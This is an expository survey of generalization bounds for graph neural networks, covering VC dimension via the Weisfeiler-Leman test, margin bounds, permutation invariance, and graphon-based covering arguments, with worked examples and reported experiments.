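Wang and colleagues say that the gains are largest on dense graphs, where structural overfitting should be worst. Computers fits this account, but CiteSeer has the fewest edges per node and the second-largest gain. A simpler explanation is that the method removes misleading neighbours. Accuracy fell clearly when Wang and colleagues removed the class information and kept a general entropy penalty, which suggests that the choice of edges matters, not just their number. All these tests use the same graph for training and testing, so they do not measure how well the method works on a different graph.

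### Error rates on random community graphs

The bounds so far must hold for many possible graphs and labels. A more precise approach is to specify how the data are generated and calculate the error itself. In the contextual stochastic block model, the communities are also the classes to predict. A node with label $y_i = \pm1$ has features drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $y_i\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. The length of $\mu$ determines how well the features separate the classes.

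Ayday and colleagues review results for a one-layer GCN on such graphs. If nodes have enough neighbours and $p$ is clearly larger than $q$, suitable fixed weights recover every label with probability approaching 1 when

$$\|\mu\| \gg \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n(p+q)}}.$$

A linear classifier that ignores the graph achieves the same when $\|\mu\| \gg \sqrt{\log n}$. With 10,000 nodes, $p = 0.15$ and $q = 0.05$, the two expressions are about 0.21 and 3.0. A node then has about 1,000 neighbours, a quarter of them from the other community. Averaging the neighbours divides the noise by about 32 and halves the mean, so the signal becomes about 16 times stronger relative to the noise.

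Graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, do not automatically improve on this. The known guarantee for recovering every label requires $\|\mu\| \gg \sqrt{\log n}$, the same condition as when using the features alone. If the features are too weak, the network cannot learn useful attention weights, and if their strength falls below a lower threshold, it misclassifies a constant fraction of the nodes.

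These results show that good weights exist, but not that training finds them. The exact results for trained networks concern GCNs with linear activations. Ayday and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2024) calculated the test error of such a network on contextual block models and found double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again. The shape of this curve depends on the strength of the community structure relative to the noise in the edges.

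In the contextual block model, the graph and the features always reflect the same classes. In 2025, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar derived the error of linear GCNs for a broader model in which the two may not match. They traced failures to this misalignment and to heterophily, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes. The 2021 transductive bound rises with alignment, but it limits only the gap between training and test error, whereas the 2025 derivation gives the test error itself.

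No comparable error rates exist yet for trained GCNs with nonlinear activations. Ayday and colleagues consider the central open problem to be finding the error of such a network on a sparse community graph when only some labels are known. The answer would show whether the network can match the best statistical methods for finding communities.

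## What permutation invariance gains, 2017 to 2025

In the tree-based proof of 2020, permutation invariance only removes the need to consider the worst ordering of the neighbours. Invariance may also bring a benefit, because a network that treats many inputs alike has fewer distinct cases to learn. Learning theorists first measured this benefit for networks that ignore the order of their entire input, and the result for message passing has a different form.

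### Reordering the whole input

*Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) studies classifiers whose output stays the same under $T$ transformations of the input, such as shifts of an image. The proof covers the inputs, rather than the models, with small balls. If the classifier never stretches distances and has a large enough margin on its $m$ training examples, every input in a ball with a training example gets that example's label. With $N$ balls, the bound on the generalization gap is of order $\sqrt{N/m}$. An invariant classifier gives one label to all $T$ transformed copies of a ball, so the copies count as one. This can reduce $N$ by a factor of $T$ and the bound by a factor of $\sqrt T$.

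The full gain requires the copies to lie further apart than the diameter of a ball. Reordering does not guarantee this, because many inputs have several similar entries, and swapping those entries hardly moves the input. For inputs with ten entries between 0 and 1, and balls of radius 0.1 in the largest coordinate difference, covering all the inputs takes $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, balls. For an invariant network, it is enough to cover one ordering of each input, which takes 1,001 balls. The bound shrinks by the square root of the ratio between these counts, about 99, which is far less than the full gain of $\sqrt{10!}$, about 1,905.

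Invariance gains nothing if the transformations leave every input unchanged. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) shows that for two-layer networks, without assumptions about the data, the invariant class is no more complex than the ordinary one but may be no simpler.

Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks*, analysed reordering directly. The possible orderings of $n$ entries divide the unit cube into $n!$ pieces of the same shape, one of which contains the inputs sorted from largest to smallest. An invariant network's behaviour on that piece determines its behaviour everywhere, and the piece has volume $1/n!$. For Lipschitz networks, they bound the generalization gap, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

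$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n!\,m^{2/n}}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on $n$. The gain is a factor of $\sqrt{n!}$, and the price is a slower rate, $m^{-1/n}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$. With ten entries, halving the first term takes 1,024 times as many examples, compared with four times as many at the usual rate. For networks that give one output per entry and reorder their outputs along with their inputs, the factor is $\sqrt{(n-1)!}$.

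The factor $\sqrt{n!}$ is probably too large. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the proof has to choose a cut-off $\alpha$ that minimises

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\int_\alpha^1\frac{dt}{\sqrt{n!\,t^n}}.$$

For $n > 2$ the minimum is of order $(n!\,m)^{-1/n}$, so the gain is a factor of $(n!)^{1/n}$, or about 4.5 for ten entries. A volume argument gives the same answer. If $m$ points are spread evenly over a region of volume $1/n!$, the gaps between them are about $(n!\,m)^{-1/n}$ wide, and a Lipschitz function can rise and fall by about that much between neighbouring points.

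On this reading, invariance has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by $n!$, but error falls so slowly with more examples that this helps little. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) also describes the gain as a larger effective number of samples. It finds a second gain, a lower dimension in the exponent of the rate, and its results extend to continuous groups of transformations.

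Sannai and colleagues apply their result to graph networks by treating the adjacency matrix as the input and the renumberings of the nodes as the transformations. A graph of 30 nodes has 900 matrix entries and $30!$ renumberings. With the smaller gain, invariance divides the bound by $(30!)^{1/900}$, which lowers it by about 8%.

Their experiment used DeepSets, a network that processes a set of vectors without regard to order, to add up 48 numbers after training on 60 examples. As the number of interchangeable vectors rose from two to eight, the measured gap fell at about the rate given by their formula. But the length of each vector also fell, from 24 to six, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the symmetry.

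### What a node cannot see

Message passing is unaffected by renumbering a graph's nodes, which applies one permutation to the whole input, and it also ignores the order of messages separately at every node in every layer. Each node receives vectors with no record of which neighbours sent them, so its update cannot distinguish two neighbours that are joined to each other from two that are joined to nodes further away.

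This is why message passing cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of triangles when all the nodes have the same features. Every node has two neighbours in both graphs, but those neighbours are joined to each other only in the triangles. No renumbering turns one graph into the other, so invariance to renumbering alone would not force a network to give them the same output.

The 1-WL test determines exactly which graphs message passing cannot tell apart. In each round, it recolours every node according to the node's current colour and how often each colour occurs among its neighbours. It separates two graphs as soon as some colour occurs more often in one than in the other. It stops when a round does not increase the number of colours, which takes at most as many rounds as there are nodes.

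For example, a four-node path and a star with three leaves both have four nodes and three edges. After one round, each node's colour depends only on its number of neighbours. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two with two, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one with three, so the test separates them. In the six-node ring and the two triangles, every node starts with the same colour and has two neighbours of that colour, so all twelve nodes get the same new colour in every round. A message-passing network therefore gives both graphs the same label, whatever its weights.

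### Counting the graphs that a network can separate

In *WL meet VC*, Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) used this limit to derive a formula for the VC dimension. For graphs with at most $n$ nodes and features that are each 0 or 1, the VC dimension of message-passing networks with $L$ layers and unlimited width is exactly $K$, the largest number of these graphs that 1-WL can separate from one another in $L$ rounds.

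The upper bound holds because any $K+1$ graphs include two that the test cannot separate. Every network gives those two the same output, so no network can label one 1 and the other 0. The bound holds however the network aggregates messages, updates nodes and reads out the result.

For the lower bound, take $K$ graphs that the test can separate. A wide enough network can reproduce the colours of all these graphs and turn each graph's colour counts into a number that identifies the graph. For each of the $K$ numbers, one unit checks whether the input graph's number is at least that large, and another checks whether it is at most that large. Combining each pair of units gives a vector with a 1 in the position of the input graph and 0 everywhere else. The last layer can then produce any of the $2^K$ labellings by giving a weight of 1 to each graph that should have label 1 and a weight of 0 to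 the others. The construction uses a width of about $2nK$.

There are seven different graphs with no node features and at most three nodes: one with a single node, two with two nodes and four with three. Each has a different list of node degrees, so one round separates them all and the VC dimension is 7.

Feedforward and recurrent bounds have no counterpart to this limit. A wide enough feedforward network can label any finite set of different input vectors in every possible way, and a recurrent network can do the same with different sequences. Bounds for those networks must therefore limit the number, size or precision of the weights. On graphs, the structure of the data also sets a limit that holds for all weights.

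### Graphs of unlimited size

The number of separable graphs $K$ grows with $n$, so the VC dimension is infinite when the graphs can be any size. Morris and colleagues show that this remains true for networks with two layers of width two. Their proof stores labels in the digits of a weight, as Koiran and Sontag's does for recurrent networks. Giving a node more neighbours lets the graph network read more digits, just as running for more steps does for a recurrent network.

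The network stores the labels $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ in one weight, written in binary as $0.1x_11x_21x_3\dots$. When a node sums this weight over $4^k$ neighbours, the digits move $2k$ places to the left, which puts $x_k$ just before the binary point. The earlier digits must then be subtracted, but their values aren't known in advance, so the graph contains one branch for each of the $2^{k-1}$ possibilities, and every branch except the correct one outputs zero. The graph for the tenth label has 512 branches, each with a node that has more than a million neighbours.

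Storing $b$ labels takes a weight of about $2b$ bits. The VC dimension of this family is exactly $b$, so it depends on the precision of the weights. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) shows that even a network with one layer and one parameter has infinite VC dimension on graphs of unlimited size, and suggests that this may inherently limit graph networks' ability to generalize. That seems too strong, because very large graphs are rare under any one distribution, and Hammer had shown that learning on trees is still possible when large trees are rare.

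Morris and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with a fixed number of weights, $p$. They merge nodes of the same colour, as D'Inverno and colleagues later did, and rewrite the network on the merged graph as a feedforward network with repeated weights. An existing theorem for piecewise polynomial feedforward networks then applies almost unchanged, because each shared weight counts only once. The table shows how the bound depends on which quantities are limited.

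| Graphs | Networks | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| At most $n$ nodes, Boolean features | $L$ layers, any width | Exactly $K$ |
| Any size, Boolean features | Two layers of width two, real weights | Infinite |
| Any size, Boolean features | The family above, weights of order $b$ bits | Exactly $b$ |
| At most $u$ colours per graph | $L$ layers, $p$ weights, piecewise linear activation | At most of order $Lp\log(pu)$ |

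The last row does not limit the number of nodes. A ring of a million nodes without features has one colour, so it counts as a single node. The number of colours appears only inside a logarithm. This dependence is the best possible up to a constant, because the digit-reading graphs have exponentially many colours.

### Testing the count on real datasets

Morris and colleagues trained networks of width 64 with up to six layers. They compared the gap between training and test accuracy with the number of graphs in the dataset that 1-WL can separate in as many rounds as the network has layers. Each cell below gives the number of graphs, then the accuracy gap in percentage points. ENZYMES contains proteins, and the other datasets contain small molecules.

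| Dataset | No layers | 1 layer | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 385; 7.0 | 595; 14.4 | 595; 39.4 | 595; 37.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 2,819; 1.5 | 3,624; 8.9 | 4,317; 16.6 | 4,317; 16.4 |
| NCI1 | 2,889; 6.5 | 3,906; 13.4 | 4,039; 16.3 | 4,039; 16.6 |
| MCF-7 | 11,533; −0.2 | 25,417; below 0.1 | 27,048; 0.1 | 27,059; −0.1 |

On Mutagenicity and NCI1, the count and the gap rise and level off together, and Morris and colleagues conclude that the results largely confirm the theory. ENZYMES and MCF-7 fit the theory less well. On ENZYMES, the gap more than doubles between one layer and three while the count stays at 595. On MCF-7, the count more than doubles but the gap barely changes, and training accuracy stays near 92%, so these networks do not use the extra distinctions to fit the training data.

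Width matters at least as much. Increasing the width of a five-layer network from 4 to 1,024 raised the gap on ENZYMES from about 6 to 45 points, although the number of separable graphs did not change. That number alone therefore cannot predict a given network's gap. This is consistent with the theorem, whose lower bound requires a very wide network.

The experiment on precision is even weaker. Morris and colleagues could not easily vary the number of bits, so they varied the width and measured how well networks fitted random labels. Wider networks fitted the labels better, but any parameter-counting bound would also predict that. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit weights made no clear difference.

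### Why the count says little about one dataset

The number of graphs that 1-WL can distinguish is usually far too large to give a generalization guarantee. With enough rounds, 1-WL can separate any two different trees, and there are about 14.8 billion trees with 30 nodes. A message-passing network of unlimited width therefore has a VC dimension of at least 14.8 billion on graphs of that size, even without node features, whereas the NCI1 dataset has 4,110 graphs.

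Counting only the graphs in the dataset does not help much. 1-WL divides the 4,110 molecules in NCI1 into 4,039 classes, so nearly every molecule has its own. The bound that Carrasco and colleagues derived from the number of classes in the sample is then about $\sqrt{4{,}039/4{,}110}$, or 0.99. The count also ignores similarity between classes, so two molecules that differ in one atom are counted the same way as two that have nothing in common.

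*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection. A more expressive network, one that can separate more graphs, has a larger VC dimension, so the theory predicts that it will generalize worse. But in practice, networks given extra information about subgraphs, such as which nodes belong to a triangle, often predict better with the same amount of training data.

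Franks and colleagues also constructed datasets in which 1-WL separates every pair of graphs after one round, but this separation does not help predict their labels. On graphs of 16 to 128 nodes, message-passing networks scored between 47.9% and 49.0% on new graphs, about the same as guessing. When subgraph information was added, the networks scored 100%.

### Replacing the count with a margin

Their alternative describes each graph by a vector that lists how often each colour occurs in each round. Suppose that all these vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$ (not the network width here) and that a gap of at least $2\lambda$ separates the two classes. The VC dimension of linear classifiers with this margin is then of order

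$$\frac{r^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

The upper bound does not depend on the number of colours. The matching lower bound requires graphs with at least about $r^2/\lambda^2$ nodes. For vectors of length 1, $r^2/\lambda^2$ is 400 at a margin of 0.05 and 100 at a margin of 0.1, however many graphs 1-WL can separate.

Extra expressive power can help by creating a margin between graphs. The six-node ring and the two triangles have identical colour vectors, so no margin separates them. If each node's starting colour also records whether it belongs to a triangle, the two graphs have no colours in common. Their normalised vectors are then perpendicular and $\sqrt2$ apart. The margin is half that distance, about 0.71, and $r^2/\lambda^2$ is at most 2.

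Extra information can also shrink the margin. Suppose one graph has ten nodes of a colour that another graph lacks. This colour contributes $10^2 = 100$ to the squared distance between their vectors. If the extra information splits the ten nodes into two colours of five, the contribution falls to $25 + 25 = 50$. If instead both graphs have ten nodes of the same colour, and the extra information gives one graph's ten nodes a different colour from the other's, the contribution rises from 0 to $100 + 100 = 200$.

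Franks and colleagues show that the margin grows if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs of different classes exceeds the largest increase between graphs of the same class. More expressive power therefore helps when it reveals differences that matter for the label, but it can hurt when it mainly separates graphs with the same label.

The experiments on real data applied linear classifiers to the colour counts, with and without information about cycles of three and four nodes. The PTC_FM and PTC_MR datasets contain chemicals tested for whether they cause cancer in rodents, and MUTAG contains chemicals tested for whether they cause mutations. Accuracies are in percent.

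| Dataset | Plain: training, test | Plain margin | With cycles: training, test | Margin with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 90.4, 34.1 | 0.023 | 97.5, 40.6 | 0.020 |
| MUTAG | 88.9, 83.7 | 0.073 | 88.6, 84.7 | 0.065 |
| PROTEINS | 79.9, 68.1 | 0.090 | 90.5, 65.2 | 0.056 |
| PTC_FM | 70.1, 55.7 | 0.196 | 72.5, 56.3 | 0.188 |
| PTC_MR | 67.0, 54.2 | 0.296 | 70.1, 55.5 | 0.121 |

The average margin fell on all five datasets, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened on four, consistent with the theory. Test accuracy still rose on four, because a better fit to the training data can outweigh a wider gap. Several of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs. The classifiers also made training errors on every dataset, while the theorem assumes clean separation between the classes.

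A small margin does not rule out good generalization either. Test accuracy was 100% on the constructed datasets with 16-node graphs, even though the subgraph information gave a margin of only 0.006, which corresponds to a VC dimension of about 28,000 for vectors of length 1.

The theory covers message-passing networks only when they act as linear classifiers on their graph vectors. Franks and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound fails for general networks, which can also separate classes that no straight boundary divides. For networks with linear activations, they prove that an idealised form of gradient descent converges to the solution with the largest margin. The proof assumes that such a network can classify the training data perfectly and that the examples closest to the boundary span the feature space. They leave open whether the result holds for nonlinear networks.

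### Expressive power that fits the task

*Towards Bridging Generalization and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) replaces the single smallest margin with a measure of how tightly each class's graph vectors cluster relative to the distance between classes. Its bound, which can be estimated from a sample, is smaller when the clusters are compact and well separated. The experiments agreed with the bound, but the paper calls for larger studies on more datasets.

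*Graph Representational Learning* (2025) compares networks that recognise different sets of subgraph patterns. Adding patterns that the labels depend on generally preserves generalization, but adding others can make the test graphs look less like the training graphs, which raises the generalization bound. Carrasco and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a more expressive network may need more training data, or test graphs closer in structure to the training graphs.

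None of these bounds yet gives a reliable rule for choosing an architecture. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists as an open question whether such bounds are tight enough to show which part of a layer to make more expressive.

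## Bounds from distances between graphs, 2022 to 2026

A count of the graphs that the 1-WL test can separate does not reflect how similar those graphs are. From 2022, theorists defined distances between graphs and covered the space of input graphs with small balls, much as Sokolić and colleagues had done for other kinds of input. The number of weights does not appear in the resulting bounds, whereas Garg and colleagues had covered the space of weights and obtained a bound that grew with the width of the network.

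### Covering the inputs

Suppose that $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover all possible graphs, and that the loss on two graphs with the same label differs by at most $\Lambda$ times the distance between them. Two graphs in the same ball are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so if they share a label, their losses differ by at most $2\varepsilon\Lambda$. If every ball held exactly its expected share of the training graphs, the generalization gap would also be at most $2\varepsilon\Lambda$. In a random sample the shares differ slightly from their expected values, and the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality bounds the total difference.

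For $\Gamma$ classes and losses of size at most $B$, Rauchwerger and Levie (2025), in *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*, bound the gap, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$2\varepsilon\Lambda + B\sqrt{\frac{2\big(2^\Gamma\kappa(\varepsilon)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{m}}.$$

The factor $2^\Gamma$ appears because each label is written as a vector of $\Gamma$ zeros and ones, and these vectors are covered too. With two classes, $\Lambda = B = 1$, and 10,000 training graphs, 25 balls of radius 0.05 give a bound of about 0.22 at 95% confidence. With 2,500 balls, the square-root term alone is about 1.18, so the bound is vacuous.

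The method therefore requires a distance under which the network is Lipschitz and a few balls cover the space of graphs. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) describes these as competing requirements. If any two different graphs are at distance 1, every loss between 0 and 1 is Lipschitz, but covering the space with balls of radius less than 1 takes a separate ball for each graph. If all graphs are at distance 0 from each other, one ball covers the space, but a network that gives two graphs different outputs is not Lipschitz.

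The loss must also be Lipschitz. This excludes a plain error count, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted class changes, so these bounds apply to smoother losses, such as the cross-entropy of the network's softmax probabilities.

### Graphs sampled from a template

*Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (Maskey, Levie and colleagues, 2022) avoids covering the space of all graphs by assuming that each class has one template. A template consists of a space of points, a kernel $W(x,y)$ that sets the weight of the edge between two points, and a function that assigns features to points. Each graph is generated by drawing $n$ points independently from the space, joining every pair with the weight from the kernel, and giving each point the features assigned by the function. For example, if the space is the interval from 0 to 1 and the kernel is $e^{-|x-y|^2}$,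 the edge between the points 0.2 and 0.7 has weight 0.78.

The network averages the messages from each node's neighbours. On the template, these averages become integrals, so the network has one fixed output for each class. As a sampled graph gains nodes, the network's output on it approaches that fixed output. For a graph with $n$ nodes and a space of dimension $D$, the expected squared difference between the two outputs is of order $\log n/n^{1/(D+1)}$. The result holds simultaneously for all networks with the same Lipschitz limits, which is necessary for the bound to apply to a trained network.

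The expected square of the largest generalization gap in the class is then, for losses between 0 and 1, at most

$$\frac{2^\Gamma}{m}\left(8\pi + C\,\mathbb E_n\left[\frac1n+\frac{1+\log n}{n^{1/(D+1)}}\right]\right),$$

apart from a term that is exponentially small in $n$. The constant $C$ reflects the complexity of the network and the templates. The part that contains $C$ shrinks as the graphs grow, so a complex network can generalize from a small number of large graphs. Earlier bounds for whole graphs had grown with the number of nodes or the degree, or at best had not improved with graph size.

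Ignoring logarithms, halving this part's contribution to the gap takes 16 times as many nodes in one dimension and 64 times as many in two. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the gap typically fell faster than this in their experiments.

The term $8\pi$ does not shrink with graph size because the training sample can contain the wrong share of each class however large the graphs are. With two classes and 4,110 graphs, the size of NCI1, it adds about 0.16 to the bound on the gap. With ten classes and the same number of graphs, it adds about 2.5, so the bound is vacuous for graphs of any size. The factor $2^\Gamma$ disappears if each class has exactly its expected share of the training graphs.

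Maskey and colleagues also evaluated the bound on 100,000 synthetic graphs of 50 nodes, using networks of one to three layers to tell two templates apart. For one-layer networks, the bound was 0.089 on one pair of templates and 0.133 on another, while the Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds were orders of magnitude larger. The two values are real guarantees, but the dataset is large and follows the assumed model exactly.

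### Reusing weights as averaging

In the tree-based proof of Garg and colleagues (2020), weight sharing keeps the number of weights small. Here it also helps because each node applies the same function to its own neighbourhood, so a graph of $n$ nodes gives $n$ evaluations of that function. If the evaluations were independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.01 for 10,000. The 2020 proof does not capture this effect.

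The evaluations are not independent, because neighbourhoods overlap. Maskey, Kutyniok and Levie (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Message Passing Networks on Mixture of Graphons*, attribute the slow rate to this correlation, which they say depends on the dimension of the space. They also note that ordinary sampling results give $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, whereas their result has to hold for all message and feature functions at once. This second explanation seems better, because the nodes themselves are drawn independently.

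Recurrent bounds do not improve with sequence length in this way. The bound of Chen and colleagues is nearly independent of sequence length at best, and otherwise grows with it. Each step of a recurrent network feeds into the next, and the analysis does not average the results or make any assumption about how the items in a sequence arise. The missing assumption matters as much as the architecture, since the 2020 graph bound makes no such assumption about nodes and does not improve with graph size either. A recurrent network that averaged its outputs over a long sequence with stable statistics might allow a similar improvement.

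The theorem assumes that the sizes of training and test graphs come from the same distribution, so the improvement with graph size does not mean that a network trained on small graphs will work on large ones. Maskey and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Yehudai and colleagues that certain networks with sum aggregation fail to generalize from small graphs to large ones.

### How realistic the templates are

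The 2022 theorem requires the kernel and the features to vary smoothly over the space. It also requires every point to have a total edge weight of at least a constant $d_{\min}$, so each node connects to a substantial share of the graph. The square root of $C$ contains the factor $1/d_{\min}^{L+1}$, which is 10,000 for three layers and $d_{\min} = 0.1$.

The most important requirement is that graphs from the same template have the same label. Maskey and colleagues defend it by comparing such graphs with isomorphic graphs, which no message-passing network can separate. The comparison is reasonable for very large graphs, because the network then produces nearly the same output for all samples from one template. It is weaker for molecules of 30 atoms, where two samples from the same template can differ considerably.

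The 2024 paper by Maskey and colleagues relaxes some of these assumptions. Edges are present or absent at random instead of carrying exact weights, and a random perturbation changes the template before each graph is drawn. The perturbation adds a term that shrinks as the number of training graphs grows, but not as $n$ grows.

The bound also allows somewhat sparse graphs. Multiplying all edge probabilities by $n^{-\alpha}$ changes the rate of the squared gap from $n^{-1/(D+1)}$ to $n^{2\alpha-1/(D+1)}$, so the bound still shrinks as graphs grow if $\alpha < 1/(2D+2)$. In one dimension the limit is $1/4$, at which a graph of 10,000 nodes has an average degree on the order of 1,000. Molecules are far outside this range, at $\alpha = 1$, because each atom has only a few bonds however large the molecule is.

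### Graphs sampled from a manifold

In *A Manifold Perspective on the Statistical Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Cerviño and Ribeiro (2024) assume that the nodes are independent random points on a manifold, a smooth space such as the two-dimensional surface of a chair. The distance between two points determines the weight of their edge. One version connects every pair of points, with weights that decrease with distance, and another connects only nearby points.

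Their network applies polynomials of the graph Laplacian, which compares each node with its neighbours. These filters must be low-pass, meaning that they suppress patterns that change sharply from one node to the next. The input features must also contain no variation above some frequency. For $L$ layers of width $r$ on a manifold of dimension $D$, the gap is at most

$$L\,r^{L-1}\left((C_1 s+C_2)\frac{a_n}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\pi^2\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{6n}\right)+r^L C_3\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/D}.$$

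The constant $s$ limits how abruptly the filters' response changes with frequency, and $a_n$ also shrinks as $n$ grows. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ depend on the shape of the manifold.

The last term shrinks slowly in high dimensions. Between 1,000 and 100,000 nodes, the power of $\log n/n$ falls from 0.083 to 0.011 in two dimensions, but only from 0.61 to 0.40 in ten. The term also includes the factor $r^L$, which is 4,096 for two layers of width 64, so even the smallest of these values gives about 44 before multiplying by the constant $C_3$. The theorem therefore describes a trend with graph size but gives no useful limit on the error.

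This result applies to a single graph, so it covers node classification. It compares the average loss over all the sampled nodes with the average over the manifold. All of these nodes have labels, and Wang and colleagues leave the transductive setting to future work.

The result for whole graphs applies to a fixed list of labeled manifolds. One sufficiently large graph from each manifold is enough for training, and the guarantee covers new graphs from the same manifolds. A network trained on points from ten chairs would thus have a guarantee for new sets of points from those chairs, but not from an eleventh.

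They tested the trend on eight node-classification datasets by training on increasingly large parts of each graph. The logarithm of the accuracy gap fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of nodes, with correlations of $-0.998$ on a citation network of 169,343 papers, $-0.969$ on Cora and $-0.953$ on CiteSeer. However, larger training graphs also contained more labelled nodes, so most theories of generalization would predict a falling gap.

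The prediction about smooth filters is more specific. Adding a penalty that lowered $s$ reduced the gap, as the bound suggests. A penalty that was too strong also reduced test accuracy, because the filters could no longer detect useful differences between nodes.

### A distance for graphs of any size

*A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks* (Levie, 2023) makes no assumption about how graphs arise, so it requires a cover of the space of all graphs of any size. Edit distance, which counts the edges that differ between two graphs, does not allow such a cover. Levie objects that edit distance always places graphs with different numbers of nodes far apart, although adding one node to a large graph barely changes the output of most graph neural networks.

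Levie instead uses graphons, which are limits of dense graphs. A graphon is a symmetric function $W(x,y)$ on the unit square with values between 0 and 1. A graph of $n$ nodes can be turned into a graphon by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal parts, one for each node. $W(x,y)$ is then 1 if an edge joins the nodes whose parts contain $x$ and $y$, and 0 otherwise.

The cut distance compares two graphons by the density of edges between groups of nodes:

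$$\delta_\square(W,V)=\inf_\phi\;\sup_{S,T}\left|\int_{S\times T}\big(W(x,y)-V(\phi(x),\phi(y))\big)\,dx\,dy\right|.$$

Here $\phi$ rearranges the nodes of $V$ to match those of $W$ as closely as possible, and $S$ and $T$ are the two groups for which the densities then differ most. For graphs with features, Levie adds a similar term for the features and uses the same rearrangement in both terms, so that nodes keep their features when they move.

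Suppose two random graphs on 1,000 nodes each include every possible edge independently with probability one half. They differ on about half of all node pairs, so their edit distance is large. But in both graphs the edge density between any two large groups of nodes is close to one half, and each graph is within about 0.03 of the constant graphon $1/2$ in cut distance.

This example reflects a general fact, the weak regularity lemma. For any error $\varepsilon$, every graph is within $\varepsilon$ of a block model whose number of blocks depends only on $\varepsilon$. A list of block models therefore covers all graphs, and for any $c > 1$ and sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, Levie obtains a cover with

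$$\kappa(\varepsilon)=2^{k^2}\text{ balls},\qquad k=\left\lceil 2^{2c/\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil .$$

The exponent is $k^2$ because a model with $k$ blocks needs a density for each pair of blocks.

With a radius of $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $c$ close to 1, the formula gives about 256 blocks and about $2^{65{,}000}$ balls. This example only illustrates the scale, because the theorem requires a smaller radius. A radius of $1/2$ is already very coarse, since the cut distance between two graphs without features is at most 1. At a radius of $1/4$, the exponent rises to about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

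Levie's generalization bound is proportional to the radius $\varepsilon$ at which

$$\frac{\kappa(\varepsilon)^2\log\kappa(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{m}{2\Gamma}.$$

The bound goes to zero as $1/\sqrt{\log\log m}$, where $m$ is the number of training graphs, so going from a million graphs to a trillion reduces it by only about 12%. In 2024, Maskey and colleagues gave the rate as $1/\log\log\sqrt m$, which is faster than Levie's formula implies.

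The 2025 bound by Rauchwerger and Levie needs a number of training graphs proportional to $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$, which reduces the number in the illustration from about $2^{130{,}000}$ to $2^{65{,}000}$. The same paper extends the analysis to directed graphs, nodes with several features, and labels that the graph does not fully determine. It also proves that the network remains Lipschitz in cut distance after the final readout.

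Levie also shows that a network gives similar results on a large graph and on a random sample of its nodes, which is commonly used to save computation. For a sample of $k$ nodes, the expected distance between the two results is at most $15\Lambda/\sqrt{\log k}$, where $\Lambda$ is now the Lipschitz constant of the network. With $\Lambda = 1$, this bound is still above 3 for a million nodes. Levie names very slow rates as the theory's main limitation and suggests looking for smaller spaces that contain most real graphs.

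### What dividing by the number of nodes changes

A single edge has the same graphon as a complete bipartite graph that joins each of 100 nodes to each of 100 others. Their cut distance is therefore zero, so a network that is Lipschitz in this distance must give them the same output. Summing over neighbors does not meet this requirement, because if every node has the feature 1, a node receives a total of 1 in the single edge and 100 in the larger graph. Dividing the sum by the number of nodes in the graph gives one half in both.

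Levie's network therefore divides every sum by $n$. A node has at most $n$ neighbours, so the result is never larger than the largest message. This removes the factor of $d$ that summing over neighbours adds at each step in the 2020 bound, and the degree no longer has to be limited.

However, this network differs from the one that Garg and colleagues studied. Because it divides each sum by the number of atoms, an atom with three identical neighbours receives a tenth of one neighbour's message in a molecule of 30 atoms and a twentieth in a molecule of 60, although its surroundings are the same. If all graphs have the same size, larger weights can undo the division, but they also raise the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. With 30 nodes and four layers, restoring the original sums can raise $\Lambda$ by a factor of up to $30^4$, or 810,000, so the bound again depends on the size of the sums.

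### Distances from computation trees

Cut distance also separates graphs that message passing cannot tell apart. For example, the six-node ring and the two triangles have different edge densities between suitable groups of nodes, so their cut distance is positive. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2024) therefore compares graphs through their computation trees.

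Their distance uses optimal transport, which measures the smallest total distance needed to move one collection of items onto another. The distance between two nodes is the difference between their features plus the transport distance between their sets of neighbours, which in turn depends on the neighbours' own neighbours. The recursion continues for as many levels as the network has layers. The version for sums divided by $n$ gives each neighbour weight $1/n$ and adds any difference in total weight to the transport distance.

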